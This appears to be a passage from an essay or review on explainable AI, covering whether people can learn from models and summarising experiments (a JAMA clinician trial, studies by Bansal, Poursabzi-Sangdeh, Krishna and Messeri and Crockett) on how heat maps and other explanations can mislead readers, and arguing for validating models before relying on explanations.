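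Krenn and colleagues had earlier suggested a test for whether an AI understands something. One condition, as quoted in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), is that the AI can "transfer its understanding to a human expert", which closely resembles Michie's highest level. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), they add that researchers who use an AI to rediscover a known law may unknowingly build the answer into the data or the program. The same caution applies to teaching experiments, which are easiest to run on ideas the experimenters already understand.

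### Whether science has anything like a chess puzzle

The AlphaZero study worked around the lack of a shared vocabulary by teaching with puzzles. In a book excerpt published in *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Grace Huckins doubts that this will work elsewhere, according to Newsroom America. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

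Chess puzzles are convenient for these experiments because a single position can illustrate an idea, AlphaZero can supply as many positions as needed, and each has a trusted answer within minutes. A hypothesis about how a drug works, by contrast, may take years to test, and the model's prediction can't replace the test. Scientists also have to give reasons that others can check, while a chess player only needs to find the right move.

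Some scientific tasks come close, particularly those where a model recognises something in an image and records supply the right answer. One is telling men's retinas from women's. Researchers could group retinal photographs by a concept vector, have doctors study them labelled with each patient's sex, and then test the doctors on new photographs. A comparison group would study the same number of photographs chosen at random. If the first group did better, its members would have learned to see something new from the network, even if none of them could say what it was. To turn that skill into a finding, someone would still have to describe and measure the difference, as Delavari and colleagues did with the blood vessels.

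## Experiments on how explanations mislead their readers

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still leave its reader with a false belief, because the reader has to interpret it. Critics of the extraction view add that people who trust the model over their own judgment will read its explanations too generously. Several experiments on clinicians, the public and people who work with explanation tools are relevant to this, though most test only part of the claim.

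### How a reader completes a heat map

Suppose a network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and a saliency map, displayed as a heat map, colours the lower part of the right lung bright red. A doctor might go from the map to a medical conclusion like this:

1. The map shows that this region had a strong influence on the network's output.
2. The doctor looks at the region and sees a cloudy patch, which can be a sign of pneumonia.
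3. The doctor assumes that the network responded to the patch.
4. The doctor assumes that the network treats such patches as signs of pneumonia for the same reasons doctors do.
5. The network now seems to be a second expert who has examined the patch and agrees.

Only the first step comes from the map. The network might instead have responded to the edge of the heart, a wire lying across the chest or a texture left by the scanner, and the map could look the same. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, as the doctor has done with the map. Testing the map for faithfulness does not test this second explanation, which is the one the doctor acts on.

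If the doctor sees no patch, the map can't show whether the network made a mistake or found a sign too faint for people to notice, so the doctor may decide based on their opinion of the network.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that clinicians may infer a mechanism where there is none, particularly when a map matches their intuition. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* gives an example from skin cancer. Dermatologists often look for signs of melanoma at the border of a mole, so a method that only picks out edges could appear to have found signs of melanoma. In that study's experiment, though, most of the techniques failed to pick out the borders.

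Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. The maps may have been inaccurate, or they may have correctly shown that the networks relied on something other than the diseased area.

### Clinicians who saw biased models

The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

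The study asked each clinician to judge two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
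|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped, done nothing or done slight harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that heat maps are a poor safeguard against biased models, but it does not show that they mislead clinicians more than the biased predictions already do.

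One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is more common in old age. To benefit from the heat maps, a clinician had to realise that low bone density was a proxy for age, and that age alone was a bad reason for the diagnosis. A clinician who thought the model might contain new medical knowledge could have mistaken low bone density for an unfamiliar sign of pneumonia.

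Later evidence also suggests that saliency maps add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The second increase was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scans again, because the surgeons saw the maps last.

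*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result, but the study used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people agree with the advice would have improved their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies have the same problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations had mostly improved people's decisions in tasks where the AI was more accurate than the people, so people could do better just by deferring to it. They designed tasks where the AI and people were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 online workers.

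In two of the tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. The third task used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), and the AI answered 65% of them correctly. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. In the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI.

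On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In all of the tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence.

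These averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right and lowers it by five when the AI is wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the overall change is almost zero:

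0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 percentage points

Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, a researcher chose a short, convincing phrase to support each possible answer. In one version of the beer task, 53% of participants found these phrases useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own highlights, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. People can evidently write persuasive arguments for wrong answers, so a persuasive argument is weak evidence that an answer is right.

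If explanations have the same effect on people who hope to learn from a model, those readers will accept more of both its real discoveries and its mistakes.

### A model that hid nothing

Bansal and colleagues produced the AI's highlights with LIME, a post-hoc method that approximates a model's behaviour, so unfaithful explanations could explain their result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing some participants the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the prediction.

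As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. Sharkey and colleagues count this ability as a form of understanding. But on ordinary flats, these people followed their model no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting their model's predictions.

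The important test used a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high had the same result.

The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who understood the model best guessed closest to its mistaken price, and these guesses may have raised their own estimates.

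### What helped people notice mistakes

In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every flat before they heard about the model. They could revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

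Both experiments led people to examine the flat itself as well as the model. A researcher can copy the third experiment by writing down what a scan appears to show before looking at the network's explanation. The warning is harder to copy, because somebody has to know in advance which cases are unusual.

Bansal and colleagues tried a different remedy, "adaptive" explanations that also included the evidence for the next most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting the AI's answer only helps people who can find a better one, and participants' overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

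The book reviews were an exception to the general pattern. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanations were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed, about 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions. Explanations may therefore reduce over-reliance when readers can easily check the answer themselves. The extraction view is about answers that readers do not already have, so this finding counts against it.

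Explanations can still help people who are looking for faults. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes saliency maps as better suited to revealing that a model has focused on the wrong thing than to explaining its decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their model's weakness by reading its weights, and used that weakness to design the unusual flats. Unlike their participants, who were pricing one flat after another, they had time to look for faults and a reason to expect them.

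### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently because they measure different things. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods about how they handle such disagreements, and 21 said they had often run into them.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers each compared five pairs of explanations of a network that predicted whether criminal defendants were at high risk of reoffending. Participants could choose the explanation they would rely on, or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of its disagreements.

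About a third of the time, participants based their decision on the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Nearly as often, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Neither reason is strong evidence that the explanation correctly describes the network. Choosing by intuition also makes discovery harder, because an explanation that revealed something new would probably look wrong.

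The instructions may have encouraged this, because Krishna and colleagues told participants to assume that the network's prediction was correct. Someone who assumes this will naturally look for good reasons to expect the defendant to reoffend, but the network could have reached a correct prediction for bad reasons. One participant did notice that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, and suspected biased data.

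Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 people who responded, seven had personal rules or favourite methods, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession, but it shows that some people who explain models for a living choose between explanations without testing them.

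### Whether a model's reputation changes the reading

The critics' claim is specifically about readers who presume the model is an expert. To test it, researchers have to change what people believe about a model while keeping its explanations the same. The experiments above did not do this in their main comparisons.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues labelled the same predictions "Model" for some participants and "Human Expert" for others. The label did not significantly change how closely people followed the predictions. Neither group saw any weights, so the result concerns trust in advice rather than how people read explanations. In an earlier study, people followed advice more when it seemed to come from an algorithm, but they had no information about how good the advice was. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think their participants relied less on the label because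 they had more experience of the predictions. If so, reputation may matter most where readers cannot judge a model's output, such as when they hope to learn something new from it.

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, varied a model's claimed expertise. Their survey experiment, with 2,675 responses, changed eight details of a medical scenario, including whether the AI was described as more accurate than human specialists. It tested what affects patients' willingness to use AI for diagnosis, not how they would interpret its explanations.

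To test the critics' claim directly, researchers could show doctors the same heat maps, tell half of them that the network outperforms specialists and the other half that it does not, and ask them all what the maps show. Some maps would highlight real signs of disease, and others artefacts that the researchers had added. If the critics are right, the first group would be more likely to describe the artefacts as signs of disease.

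Researchers could also borrow a control from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). In ten cases, the study gave clinicians an AI's recommended insulin dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling the contributions among the features, without telling them it was false. Comparing responses to false and real explanations can show whether people respond to the content of an explanation or merely to having one.

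### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend this concern from individual decisions to science as a whole. They argue that scientists who trust AI to overcome their own limitations may come to believe they understand more about the world than they do, and they describe three such illusions.

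The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. For example, a scientist who builds a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy might overestimate how well they understand the phenomenon. Psychologists have tested for this illusion mostly outside science. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and students did the same after answering test questions with AI assistance.

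The first of these results is closest to the critics' claim. If people feel they understand something better because scientists understand it, they may feel the same when a model seems to understand it. But the participants were members of the public, and none was studying an explanation of a trained model. Researchers could ask scientists to rate their understanding of a phenomenon and predict the result of a new experiment, both before and after reading such an explanation. If their ratings rose but their predictions did not improve, the explanation would have produced an illusion of understanding.

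The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that the hypotheses that can be tested with AI tools are all the hypotheses there are. Explanations could encourage this belief because they can refer only to information the model received. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, for example, received no information about intensive care. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its data and its developers.

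Messeri and Crockett expect these last two illusions to occur if AI tools come to dominate research. They support these predictions with related evidence. For example, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers began to rely more on participants' self-reports and less on observing behaviour. This evidence makes the predictions plausible but is not a test of them.

### Validation before explanation

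In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods cannot reliably explain a medical model's individual decisions to doctors or patients. They recommended thoroughly testing how well the model performs instead, including on patients from other hospitals. Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year. They said post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, meaning a false impression of understanding the model better.

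Jabbour and colleagues' trial supports validating models before clinicians use them. Good predictions helped clinicians, bad ones did considerable harm, and heat maps made little difference to either effect. A hospital could have rejected the biased models by testing them beforehand, but its diagnoses would have been worse if it had relied on clinicians to spot the bias in heat maps.

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review, found no study in which clinicians had comprehensively validated the explanations of a kidney-disease model. The studies that used explanations generally did not test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions or benefited patients.

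Other researchers, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations in medicine. The pneumonia project is a good argument for their view. A model that had learned the misleading asthma pattern could pass any validation based on hospital records, but researchers found the problem by reading a rule.

A hospital can safely use a well-tested network without knowing what it detects, but a researcher who wants to learn what it detects has to validate the explanation's claim separately, as Delavari and colleagues did with retinas.
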